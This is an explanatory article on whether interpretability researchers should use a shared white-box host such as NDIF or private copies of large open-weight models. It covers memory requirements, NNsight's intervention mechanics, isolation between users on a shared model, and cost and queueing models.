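# Shared hosting or separate copies of large AI models for safety and interpretability research

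## What is the choice between a shared host and a private copy?

Interpretability is the study of how AI models compute their answers. Researchers in this field, and many who work on AI safety, need to inspect and change a model's internal computations while it runs. A single graphics card is enough for a small model. For the largest models, a research lab can either load a private copy on machines it controls or send its experiments to a shared host, a service that keeps the model loaded and runs experiments on it for many labs. The main shared host is the publicly funded US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF).

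Take a lab that wants to know how Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, keeps track of the people in a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right continuation is "John". Somewhere between input and output the model works out which name has already had its turn. To find the place, the lab runs both prompts, copies the internal values at one layer and one word position from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer moves from "John" back towards "Mary". This technique is activation patching. The usual measure is the gap *d* between the model's score for "Mary" and its score for "John":

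restored share = (*d* patched − *d* second prompt) / (*d* first prompt − *d* second prompt)

A result of 0 means the copied values made no difference, and a result of 1 means they fully restored the first answer. The lab then repeats the test for every position in every layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and the prompt has about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a full sweep takes around 1,900 runs.

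The values that the lab copies are activations, which the model computes afresh for every input. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they stay the same between runs. An intervention is any deliberate change to the activations during a run, and many are simpler than patching. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three neurons in one layer of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to a fixed value, and the model reversed the meaning of its continuation, producing "lie" instead of "truth". Such work needs white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's internals.

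An ordinary commercial API (the interface through which a program sends requests to a model) does not give that access. It takes text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The lab could confirm that the answer flips between the two prompts, but it could not copy activations from one run into the other. NDIF's *The Fabric* makes the same distinction between its own service and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Secrecy is only part of the reason, because the restriction also affects open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone may download under the terms of a licence. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, but the standard programs for serving a model to many users, such as vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, offer only black-box access, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out. The lab therefore could not patch an open-weight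 model served through one of these programs either.

### How much memory the weights take

The lab could download the weights and run the model itself, but a large model may not fit on one server. A model runs at a reasonable speed only if its weights are in the memory of the GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. Each parameter, or single weight, usually takes up 16 bits (two bytes), so a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 810 GB for its weights alone. A common server for AI research has eight GPUs with 80 GB each, for a total of 640 GB.

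| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 8 bits | 640 GB servers needed, 16 / 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 1 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 2 / 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 3 / 2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 4 / 2 |

These figures are minimums because the experiment also takes up space. Saving one activation vector per token at each layer of Llama 3.1 405B adds about 4 GB for a 1,000-token text and about 130 GB for a batch of 32 such texts.

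Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit on model size for a lab with 80 GB GPUs at about 70 billion parameters. With a larger model, the lab has to cover the hardware costs, split the model across several machines, and make its experiment code work with the split. A researcher studying names in sentences would therefore also have to do distributed systems engineering.

Rounding every weight from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory (see the 8-bit column), so Llama 3.1 405B fits on one server. The rounded model behaves much like the original on most tasks, but its internal values differ slightly everywhere, so a lab that studies those values is, strictly speaking, studying a different model. This may be harmless for a coarse question about which layers matter, but the lab would want to check a claim about individual neurons against the 16-bit version, which requires a second server.

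The last model in the table, Mistral Large 4, shows where open-weight models are heading. The French developer Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral's documentation gives 1.05 trillion parameters in total, all of which have to fit in memory even though only 49 billion are "active".

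A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves arithmetic but leaves the GPU memory it needs almost unchanged. Much of each layer consists of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, this model has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, plus one that is always on. (The same report, citing the model card, gives 52 billion active parameters.) The router picks again for every token and in every layer, and nobody knows the picks in advance. If it chose evenly and at random, a prompt of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in a layer, since the chance that all 100 tokens miss a given expert is (1 − 4/128)¹⁰⁰, or roughly 4%. Real routers choose less evenly, but any expert missing from GPU memory still has to be fetched from somewhere slower in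 the middle of the run. For Mistral's previous large model, a mixture of experts with 675 billion parameters, NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* specifies more than one server for the 16-bit version and a single server of newer H200 or B200 GPUs for the 8-bit one.

Many labs have stayed with small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and recorded the capability of the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. The survey comes from the team that built NDIF, which has an interest in blaming the hardware, and the paper says only that engineering barriers "may" explain the gap. Small models also have advantages, since a sweep of 1,900 runs finishes quickly and researchers can build on results from earlier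 papers. The survey is also two years old, and small models have become far more capable since. Still, it shows that most of the field worked on weaker models when better open ones had been available for some time.

### Sharing machines and sharing a model

A university lab that cannot buy two servers will often use a shared computing cluster. This kind of sharing is different from what NDIF offers, though the two are easy to confuse.

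To use a cluster, a lab applies for an allocation, waits in a queue, and receives some servers for its exclusive use. It loads the model and runs its code, and when its time is up, the servers go to someone else. If ten labs want to study Llama 3.1 405B in the same week, each loads its own 810 GB copy. A shared host keeps one copy loaded, and all ten labs send their experiments to it. Sharing suits this work because a single patching run may need the model for only a fraction of a second, while a cluster's scheduler allocates whole machines for minutes or hours. NDIF is itself a cluster user, since it occupies servers on a public supercomputer and shares the models it loads there.

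Sharing a loaded model doesn't by itself give researchers access to its internals. Several academic centres in the US run services in which many researchers use one copy. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a government supercomputing centre, loads models into vLLM and keeps them ready (ALCF, 2025). The research cloud Jetstream2 (2025) counted 191 users of its service's web interface in the first months. NRP's *Available Models*, the catalogue of the National Research Platform, includes a model with a trillion parameters, larger than anything NDIF lists. Researchers reach the platform's models through an OpenAI-compatible interface that only accepts and returns text, so the lab with the patching experiment could not use it, even though the model's weights are public and the machine is academic.

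The arrangements line up as follows for an open-weight model.

| Arrangement | What labs share | Who loads the model | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned machines | Nothing | The lab | Yes |
| Rented cloud servers | Hardware, one customer after another | The lab | Yes |
| Cluster allocation | Hardware, through a queue | The lab | Yes |
| Black-box API | A loaded model | The provider | No |
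| White-box host (NDIF) | A loaded model | The host | Yes, through the host's software |

The options in the first three rows all produce a private copy, even on public hardware. The last row is the only option that lets a lab change activations without holding the weights.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

A team at Northeastern University, directed by the computer scientist David Bau, develops the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, according to NDIF. The National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the project $9 million to build a transparent platform for studying the internal computations of large models, which academia then lacked. Northeastern University (2024) announced the grant on 2 May 2024. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*,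 a compilation of public award data, dates the agreement from May 2024 to April 2028 and shows $6.19 million committed by August 2025. Delta belongs to NSF's wider computing portfolio, so the award probably understates what the host costs the public. The original plan was to use DeltaAI, a newer NCSA cluster, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the project's home page as stored in June 2026, lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40 GPUs each, all on Delta. It marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", or loaded and ready, and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which in model serving usually means available but slower to start. Researchers write their experiments in NNsight, an open-source Python library that can run them on a lab's own machine or send them to NDIF, and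 eligible users pay nothing.

Memory limits explain much of that list. An H200 has 141 GB, so the large server holds about 1,130 GB. Llama 3.1 405B fits at 16 bits and DeepSeek R1 fits at 8 bits, the precision in which its developer released it, but the two together would need about 1,480 GB. Mistral Large 4 does not fit at 16 bits, and at 8 bits it would leave less than 80 GB for all users' experiments. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, which describes the design, gives the example of a researcher sending code to a model of one trillion parameters, but the hardware of June 2026 could barely hold one. The two largest models on the list date from July 2024 and January 2025, which is old for this field. However, in autumn 2025 NDIF (2025) invited researchers to a pilot for loading other models on request, and the home page of June 2026 offers deployment on demand.

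NDIF is most useful to a lab today for models of about 70 billion to 700 billion parameters whose weights are public but which are too large for the lab's own machines. Licences can further limit which models NDIF can offer. Mistral lets anyone download and run Large 4, but providing it to others as a service requires a separate commercial licence, as news.at reports from the model card. A private copy is plainly within these terms, but a free academic host might have to ask Mistral for permission.

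A lab can compare the two arrangements on cost, access, independence and reproducibility, and neither may be better on all four. Cost is the money and staff time spent on each useful experiment, including the expense of GPUs that sit idle. Access is whether a lab can run the experiment at all, which requires either the budget for a private copy of a very large model or admission to a shared host. Independence is a lab's freedom to choose its model, method and timing without anyone's permission, and to keep unpublished work to itself. Reproducibility is whether somebody else can later run the same experiment on the same weights and software and get the same result. The lab with the patching experiment would probably do well on cost and access by sending its 1,900 runs to NDIF, but its independence and the reproducibility of its work would depend on the host's decisions, including how long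 it keeps offering Llama 3.1 405B.

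## How can many researchers alter one running model without disturbing each other?

A lab with a private copy of a model can change it freely because nobody else depends on it. On a shared host, another lab may start a run on the same weights a moment later and want to study the model as its developer released it. NDIF handles this mainly through the way researchers write experiments in NNsight. The researcher specifies what should happen at certain points in a run, the host carries out those instructions during that run, and the model is unchanged afterwards.

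When it was first published, NNsight sent the host a graph, which lists operations and the connections between them. Recent versions send Python code instead. Requests follow mostly the same route in both designs, but it is easier to see from the graph design why sharing can be safe.

### From the laptop to the GPU and back

The three-neuron experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, in which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues turned "truth" into "lie", needs only three lines of NNsight for the intervention itself. With simplified names, they look like this:

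```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    projection.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

Here `projection` is part of layer 16, the seventeenth of the model's 32 layers because Python counts from zero. Each layer contains a small network that expands a token's vector to 14,336 values, called neurons, and then projects them back down to 4,096. The second line sets three neurons to 10 just before that projection. The `-1` restricts the change to the last token of the prompt, and the colon before it selects every prompt in the batch, which here is only one. The third line marks the model's output to be sent back to the laptop.

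When the script starts, NNsight downloads the model's configuration from Hugging Face and builds a "meta" model on the laptop. The meta model has every layer but records only the shape and number format of each weight, so any laptop can handle it without ever holding the roughly 16 GB of weights. The download also works as an access check. Developers can restrict a model on Hugging Face to people who have accepted its licence, as Meta does with Llama, and nobody else can download the configuration. NDIF thus lets the developer decide who may use a restricted model.

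Without weights there are no neurons to set when Python reaches the second line, so NNsight records the operation for later, a technique called deferred execution. Each `.input` or `.output` is a placeholder for a value that will exist once the model runs, and any operation on a placeholder adds a step to the record and produces a new placeholder. PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write neural networks, keeps a similar record when it computes gradients. The NNsight team considered an interface like that of Penzai, a Google DeepMind library for similar work, but chose ordinary PyTorch code inside a Python `with` block because it was easier to use and read, according to the team's forum post *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*.

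With deferred execution, researchers may discover mistakes late. Someone who tries to add a vector of 4,096 numbers to one of 14,336 might not learn that the sizes don't match until the request has waited its turn on the server. To catch such mismatches earlier, NNsight can first simulate the run on the researcher's laptop using PyTorch's fake tensors, which record the shape of an array but not the numbers in it.

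At the end of the `with` block, NNsight converts the record to JSON, a plain text format, and sends it to NDIF's web server. The server puts the request in a queue, and a router passes it to the machines that hold the right model. Llama 3.1 8B fits on a single GPU, but NDIF splits the weights of Llama 3.1 405B over many GPUs, and each GPU's portion is called a shard. One shard receives the request and forwards the complete record to the others. The shards start once they all have it.

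Splitting a model across GPUs complicates interventions, because the values that a researcher wants to change may be on different GPUs. If a host divided the layer in the example evenly over eight GPUs, neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 would be on the first, fourth and fifth. During the run, NDIF tracks which GPU holds which part, gathers the parts into one complete tensor, applies the researcher's operations and redistributes the result. The line of code that sets the neurons is the same whether the model runs on one GPU or sixteen.

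After the run, the shard that first received the request places the marked values in storage and notifies the laptop over an open connection. The laptop downloads them and the script continues. NNsight deletes every other intermediate value during the run, as soon as no remaining step needs it. The `.save()` call keeps a marked value by adding a dummy step that never releases it.

How much data the server returns depends on what the researcher saves. The example saves a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens at each of the prompt's five positions, or roughly 1.3 MB at 16 bits. The script then finds the highest score on the laptop. If it did this inside the `with` block, the server would return a single number. This makes little difference for one short prompt, but the lab with 1,900 patching runs on Llama 3.1 405B would download about 7 GB if it saved every score at all 15 positions.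 If it computed the gap *d* between "Mary" and "John" on the server, it would download 1,900 numbers. The lab could also group many runs into a session, which NNsight sends as a single request. A later run in the session can use values from an earlier one without sending them to the laptop and back.

### The intervention graph

The record that the laptop sends is an intervention graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define it by starting with the model. One run of the model is a computation graph *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*). The set *V* contains variable nodes, which are values such as activations. The set *A* contains apply nodes, which are operations such as the projection in layer 16. The set *E* contains arrows, and each arrow leads either from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces:

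*E* ⊆ (*V* × *A*) ∪ (*A* × *V*)

An operation can take many values as input and produces one, which may be a bundle of several tensors. Each value comes from only one operation but can be an input to many. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, so the computer can always find an order in which to run the operations.

A researcher's edit is a small computation graph, *C*′ = (*V*′, *A*′, *E*′), with two sets of arrows connecting it to the model's graph. Getters read from the model by connecting one of its values to an operation in the edit, and setters write to the model by connecting a value in the edit to one of the model's operations. Connecting the graphs this way is called interleaving, and the intervention graph is the union of all the edits in the experiment. The line that sets the three neurons has the following parts.

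| Part | Definition | In the three-neuron experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Getter | *G* ⊆ *V* × *A*′ | From the 14,336 neuron values to the overwriting operation |
| Edit | *C*′ | The operation that overwrites three values with 10, and its result |
| Setter | *S* ⊆ *V*′ × *A* | From the changed values to the projection in layer 16 |

The definition only adds arrows, but in the running program the changed values replace the original ones as the input to the projection, and the remaining 15 layers compute from there. The `.save()` line is also an edit, with a getter but no setter because it only reads the output.

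A badly chosen edit could create a cycle. If a researcher tried to copy the output of layer 20 into layer 10 during the same run, layer 10 would have to wait for layer 20, which the model cannot compute until layer 10 has finished. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that, for every getter (*v*, *a*′) and every setter (*v*′, *a*), there is no directed path from *a* to *v* and none from *v*′ to *a*′. The first condition means that an edit may not read a value that depends on the operation it writes to, which rules out the copy from layer 20 to layer 10. The second imposes the same order inside the edit, so the value being written may not feed into the operation that receives the reading.

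The rule has to apply to each edit separately. The paper's own example changes layer 16 and then saves the final output, which depends on layer 16. If the rule covered every getter and setter in an experiment at once, it would forbid this.

In practice the restriction is a minor inconvenience for researchers. Someone who wants to feed layer 20 back into layer 10 can save the value in one run and insert it in the next run of the same session. Activation patching needs only one run, because both prompts can go through the model side by side in one batch. In another example from the paper, one prompt asks for the city of the Colosseum and the other for the city of the Louvre. The edit copies a single vector from the Colosseum prompt to the Louvre prompt at layer 5, and the model's answer for the Louvre changes from "Paris" to "Rome". The edit creates no cycle because it reads and writes at the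 same layer.

### Why the next user finds the model unchanged

Setting three neurons to 10 does not leave them at 10 for the next user, because neuron values are activations, which do not carry over between runs. But the code that sets them could remain. NNsight changes a run by attaching hooks to the model, which are functions that PyTorch executes whenever the computation reaches a particular module, such as the projection. A forgotten hook would keep setting neurons to 10 in other people's experiments, and nothing in their code would explain the odd results. NNsight attaches hooks only to the modules an experiment uses and removes them when the run ends. Researchers who write hooks by hand on private copies fairly often forget to remove them, but the mistake then spoils only one lab's results.

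The weights need separate protection because they persist from run to run. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, users cannot access the loaded weights directly and instead work with a copy. A lab can then test the effect of changing some weights without altering the originals.

Researchers can even do some kinds of training without changing the shared model. LoRA, a popular method, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains two small matrices, whose combined effect the program adds to the output of a module. The paper includes code that trains such an addition for the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B on the remote machine. The matrices are part of the request, and the server returns them to the laptop at the end. A lab that wants to retrain all 70 billion weights needs a private copy, because it would otherwise change the model that everybody else is studying.

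### Taking turns or sharing a batch

So far the labs have used the model one after another, which is called sequential co-tenancy. The host keeps the weights loaded, takes a request from the queue, runs it, removes its hooks and takes the next. The model handles only one lab's activations and interventions at a time, which makes it fairly easy to keep labs apart. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe NDIF as working this way, with a separate pass through the model for each user.

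If a host runs sessions one at a time, a long session from one lab, such as a training loop with thousands of steps, may make the others wait until it finishes. This also wastes some of the host's capacity, because a GPU can usually process several short prompts together in little more time than it needs for one.

Parallel co-tenancy puts requests from several users into the same batch, so the activations at a given layer form one tensor in which each prompt has its own rows. Suppose the three-neuron prompt occupies row 0 and another lab's four prompts occupy rows 1 to 4. The colon in `projection.input[:, -1, ...]` would normally select all five rows, so the edit would also set neurons to 10 in the other lab's prompts. To prevent this, the host has to record which rows belong to each experiment and give it only its own slice. The colon then selects only that experiment's prompts. Fiotto-Kaufman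 and colleagues planned to use this approach and to keep gradients flowing correctly through the slices.

The NNsight library now has much of the mechanism needed for parallel co-tenancy. Its documentation for version 0.8.4, which the developers uploaded in November 2026, shows how one researcher can put several prompts into a batch, each with its own block of code that can access only that prompt's rows. Extending this to prompts from several researchers is a natural step, but it is unclear whether NDIF has taken it. NDIF tells prospective users that they share preloaded models "simultaneously", which could mean that their requests run in a common batch or simply that many people have access to a model at once. NNsight also has a wrapper for vLLM, a serving program built to batch requests from many users. NDIF could plausibly use this for parallel co-tenancy, but the wrapper's existence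 doesn't prove that its server does. Sequential co-tenancy is the last arrangement the team has clearly documented, and a lab planning its work should assume it still applies.

Sharing a batch would also bring back some interference, even if the rows were perfectly separated. All the prompts in a batch move through the layers together, so if one lab's code runs slowly at layer 16, every other lab has to wait. If one experiment runs out of memory, it may crash the whole batch. Results may also shift very slightly, because GPU software can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the rounding then differs in the last digits. This is harmless for most experiments, but a lab comparing activations digit by digit would notice the difference and might not realize that another lab's prompt had caused it.

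### Sending Python code instead of a graph

By 2021, Anthropic had built Garçon, a tool for interpretability experiments whose design differed from that of the original NNsight. Garçon let the company's researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster by attaching hooks that could run arbitrary code. Such code can do anything the surrounding program can, including changing the weights, so two people could not safely share a loaded model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, each Garçon user therefore had to start a separate instance. They were presenting a rival design, but their reasoning is sound. A company with plenty of GPUs may be willing to run one copy per user for its own staff, but a public host with a handful of servers could not run that many.

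NNsight used the graph to avoid this expense. NNsight supported 217 basic PyTorch operations, and an experiment combined these with a few special constructs. The host received a description of a calculation rather than a program, and could in principle examine every step before running any of it.

NNsight has since stopped using a fixed graph. In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) proposed changes for version 0.5.16 that included a new way of packaging experiments for NDIF, in which the library would send a function's source code instead of its compiled bytecode. Bytecode differs between Python versions, so the old method caused problems when, for example, a laptop ran Python 3.10 and the server ran 3.11. This account comes from an automated reviewer's summary of the changes, but the developers' notes on individual edits are consistent with it. Bytecode is also executable code, so NNsight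 must have switched from graphs to programs before January 2026.

NNsight's current documentation confirms the general approach. Researchers write "ordinary Python" in the `with` block, following the order in which the model runs, and NNsight interleaves this code with the model's own computation. When the code reads the output of layer 6, it pauses until the model reaches that layer, then receives the real tensor and continues. When the code assigns a new value, the model continues with that value. The rule against cycles still applies in a simpler form. Code that has already waited for layer 20 can no longer change layer 10, because layer 10 has finished.

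This gives researchers more freedom. While NNsight was recording a graph, the values did not exist yet, so an ordinary `if` statement could not depend on them, and loops on the server needed NNsight's own substitutes for standard Python features. With real values, the patching lab could apply a patch only when the model's first choice is "John", or stop a sweep as soon as the restored share passes 0.9. Fiotto-Kaufman's changes also added a function that sends a lab's own code modules with the request, which helps if the lab has written, for example, a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that splits activations into more interpretable features) that NDIF has not installed. Another addition lets the server pass values back to the laptop during a run, so that part of the experiment runs there. This resembles Petals, a peer-to-peer system in which the researcher's code always stays on the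 researcher's machine.

NDIF now receives programs, as Garçon did, which also removes the protection that the graph provided. The argument that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made against Garçon implies that programs from different users should not share a model without further precautions. Even a well-meaning researcher could alter the model for every later user by mistakenly changing a weight instead of an activation. A graph format can rule out that mistake, but a host that accepts Python code has to prevent it by other means.

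A host can isolate users' code in several ways, each with a drawback. It can limit which Python functions and libraries an experiment may use, which removes some of the new freedom. It can run each user's code in a separate, restricted process and pass only the relevant activations between that process and the model, which protects the weights well but is slow when the tensors are large. It can also give every user a separate instance, as Garçon does, but this loses the savings from sharing. With any of these options, the host also needs limits on time and memory, because a program, unlike a finite acyclic graph, can loop forever. A separate restricted process seems the best compromise for a public host, since most experiments touch only a few layers and the tensors involved are usually small compared with the weights.

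Fiotto-Kaufman's changes concern the researcher's side of the connection, so they do not show which of these NDIF relies on. NDIF's server software is public, and a lab with the right expertise can examine it, but few interpretability researchers will have the time or the security background.

A lab can at least check whether the model has changed during its experiment. The patching experiment already measures *d* for both unpatched prompts to calculate the restored share. If the lab measures both values again after the sweep and they match, apart from tiny rounding differences, a lasting change to the weights or a forgotten hook is unlikely to have affected its results. This adds only two runs to the 1,900. The check would miss disturbances that began and ended during the sweep, but repeating it every hundred runs or so would catch most of those too.

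## When does one shared copy cost less than many private ones?

A model in GPU memory costs the same per hour whether one person uses it or twenty. Amanda Stent, who directs an AI institute at Colby College in the US, made this argument in a post to the Corpora mailing list asking whether anyone planned to host large language models for researchers on shared infrastructure. She wrote that use at most academic institutions would be "a little bursty", and she doubted that funding agencies would buy every institution a GPU cluster for its own copy of the latest Llama.

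Her argument is strong when the alternative is a private copy that runs all month. It is weaker when labs rent a server for an afternoon, because they pay only while they work. The number of labs that must share a copy before it saves money depends heavily on which of these arrangements it replaces.

### Always-on, rented and shared copies

Suppose *N* labs want to use the same model. Each keeps its own copy loaded for *h* hours a month, and the GPUs compute for a fraction *b* of those hours. The GPUs are idle the rest of the time, while the researcher fixes code or studies a plot. A copy costs *C* per hour, and an average month has 730 hours.

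| Arrangement | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Private copies, always on | 730 · *N* · *C* |
| Private copies, rented when needed | *N* · *h* · *C* |
| *k* shared copies, always on | 730 · *k* · *C* |

The first row also applies to labs that buy their own servers, since the purchase price doesn't fall when a server is idle. One shared copy costs less than always-on private copies once two labs use it. It costs less than renting by the hour only if the labs would together have rented more than the 730 hours in a month (*N* · *h* > 730).

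Suppose a lab has the model loaded for 36.5 hours a month, or about one working day a week, with *b* = 0.1. Its GPUs compute for 3.65 of those hours, enough for almost three of the 1,900-run patching sweeps at 2.4 seconds per run. A shared copy breaks even with renting at 20 such labs.

The saving grows as more labs join, until the copy is full. Together the labs need *N* · *h* · *b* hours of computation a month, and one copy supplies 730 · *ρ* hours, where *ρ* is the utilisation that the host can sustain. At *ρ* = 0.7 a copy supplies 511 hours, enough for 140 labs. After that the host needs a second copy. With many labs, *k* is therefore close to *N* · *h* · *b* / (730 · *ρ*), and most of the terms cancel:

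cost of renting / cost of sharing ≈ *ρ* / *b*

In the example this is 0.7 / 0.1, so sharing can cut the cost of renting by at most a factor of seven. An always-on private copy would be busy for 0.5% of the month, a rented copy for 10% of the hours the lab pays for, and a full shared copy for 70%. Renting removes the idle days between working sessions, and sharing a loaded model also uses the idle minutes within them.

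### What a server costs

Llama 3.1 405B fits at 16-bit precision on one server with eight H200 GPUs, the same type as NDIF's largest machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists such a server at $47.76 an hour when reserved in advance. AWS planned to revise its prices in October 2026, so the dollar amounts below are approximate.

| Labs | Private, always on | Private, rented | One shared copy |
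|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $174,000 a month | $8,700 | $34,900 |
| 20 | $697,000 | $34,900 | $34,900 |
| 60 | $2.09 million | $105,000 | $34,900 |
| 140 | $4.88 million | $244,000 | $34,900 |

Five labs would pay four times as much to share a copy as to rent their own. With 140 labs, sharing would cut the monthly cost per lab from $1,743 to $249.

The break-even point stays at 20 labs at any hourly price, as long as everyone pays the same price. A higher price only increases the savings from choosing the cheaper option. AWS first raised the hourly rate for this server from $34.61 to $39.80, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. It raised the rate again by about 20% on 1 July, as Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) had said it would. Together, the two increases come to about 38%.

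In practice the host and the labs often pay different prices, because a host that runs all year can get a discount by committing to a year's use. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, a third-party price calculator, listed a server with eight H100 GPUs at $55.04 an hour on demand in April 2026 and $34.68 with a one-year commitment. If the host pays the lower rate and the labs pay the higher one, the shared copy breaks even at 13 labs.

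Reserved blocks also don't suit a lab that works in short sessions. The minimum reservation is one day, according to ITPro, so a lab that wants the model for four hours on each of nine days would pay for 216 hours. A shared copy would break even with four such labs. The lab could fit its work into two consecutive days, but this would rarely be practical, because a surprising result on the first afternoon may take a week to understand.

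Labs can make private copies cheaper by shopping around for GPUs. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists eight H100s at $38.32 an hour. Specialist providers charged around $2 to $3.50 an hour per H100 in September 2026, according to *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of a document-search assistant that an astronomy group ran on one GPU. At those rates, eight H100s would cost at most $28 an hour, which is less than the committed AWS rate. A host paying that AWS rate would need 25 labs to compete, though it could rent from the same provider as the labs.

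Sharing a small model saves little money. A lab that needs a single H100 for 36.5 hours a month pays a specialist provider between about $73 and $128. Even a sevenfold reduction would save little more than $100, and learning another system could easily take up researcher time worth that much. The financial case for a shared host therefore depends on models that need a whole server or more.

### How busy the GPUs are

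The sevenfold limit depends on the assumption that a rented copy computes only a tenth of the time. Changing *b* does not change the 20-lab break-even point, but it does change how much labs can save by sharing beyond that point.

| *b* | Largest saving over renting, at *ρ* = 0.7 | Labs that fill one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14-fold | 280 |
| 0.1 | 7-fold | 140 |
| 0.29 | 2.4-fold | 48 |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 28 |
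| 0.7 | None | 20 |

In the last row, the shared copy reaches capacity just as it breaks even. A lab that keeps its rented GPUs busy more than 70% of the time, for instance by training sparse autoencoders overnight, uses them more fully than the host would.

The 0.29 in the table is the average compute utilisation that Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) measured on a university research cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*. They monitored 319 A100 GPUs every tenth of a second for ten days in autumn 2024, during which researchers from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. The jobs used 16% of GPU memory. Half of them averaged less than 5% compute utilisation, and some reserved a GPU for more than eight hours without ever using it.

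This is weak evidence about interpretability research, since chemistry and chemical engineering took up about 60% of the reserved GPU time and computer science about 5%. The measure is also too low for the cost model, which needs the share of time during which a job occupies the GPU. Sheinberg and colleagues measured the share of an A100's 108 processing units that was active. A job that keeps one unit running all day scores below 1%, yet on a host that runs one job at a time it would block everyone else all day. If a host put several labs' prompts into one batch, it could use some of the spare units too, and *ρ* / *b* would then understate the saving.

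*Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) uses a measure closer to *b*, the proportion of time a GPU is running any computation. On Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, about 75% of jobs used their GPUs for at most half of their runtime. This figure counts every job equally, so a minority of long, busy jobs could still account for most of the machine's hours. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) gives an expected, not measured, average utilisation below 30% when each research student has a dedicated machine.

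These figures make it plausible that *b* is below 0.5 for a typical academic job, but they don't establish that it is as low as 0.1. In interpretability work, *b* probably varies more between tasks than between labs. A researcher who tries one patch, looks at the result and thinks about the next may keep the GPUs busy for a few percent of the session, while the same researcher's automated sweep might keep them busy almost continuously. It would make sense for a lab to explore on a shared host and rent a server for long, predictable runs.

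### The price of a busy host

A shared copy saves the most when it is rarely idle, but then its users have to wait. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the average time *W* that a job spends in the queue:

*W* = *λ* · E[*S*²] / (2 · (1 − *ρ*))

Here *λ* is the average number of jobs arriving per second, *S* is a job's running time, and E[*S*²] is the average of the squared running times. The load *ρ* equals *λ* times the average running time. The formula assumes that jobs arrive independently at random moments and that one copy runs them one at a time in order of arrival. The second assumption fits sequential co-tenancy, the arrangement that NDIF's developers have documented.

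If every job takes 2.4 seconds and the load is 70%, about 0.29 jobs arrive per second. The average wait is then about 3 seconds (0.29 × 5.76 / 0.6), which few researchers would mind.

If one job in a thousand takes ten minutes, and slightly fewer jobs arrive so that the load stays at 70%, the average running time rises only from 2.4 to 3.0 seconds. But the average squared running time rises from 5.76 to about 366, because 600² is 360,000, and the average wait rises to about 140 seconds. Long jobs now occupy the copy for 14% of the time. Anyone who submits a job while a long one is running waits five minutes on average for that job to finish, and then for the jobs already queued.

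| Load | Wait, all jobs 2.4 seconds | Wait, one job in 1,000 takes ten minutes | Largest saving over renting, at *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 second | 1 minute | 5-fold |
| 70% | 3 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 7-fold |
| 90% | 11 seconds | 9 minutes | 9-fold |

Raising load from 70% to 90% increases the saving by less than a third but nearly quadruples the wait. A host with mixed jobs therefore has good reason to leave some capacity unused. Real waits will sometimes be longer than the formula predicts, because researchers share conference deadlines and so do not submit jobs independently.

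A wait of 2.4 minutes is still short compared with waits on an ordinary cluster. On the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored, the median wait was nearly two hours for a single GPU and two days for several. The comparison is a little unfair, since a cluster user then has the GPUs for hours, while a user of the shared host gets one turn. But a lab needs only one turn to test whether a single patch changes an answer.

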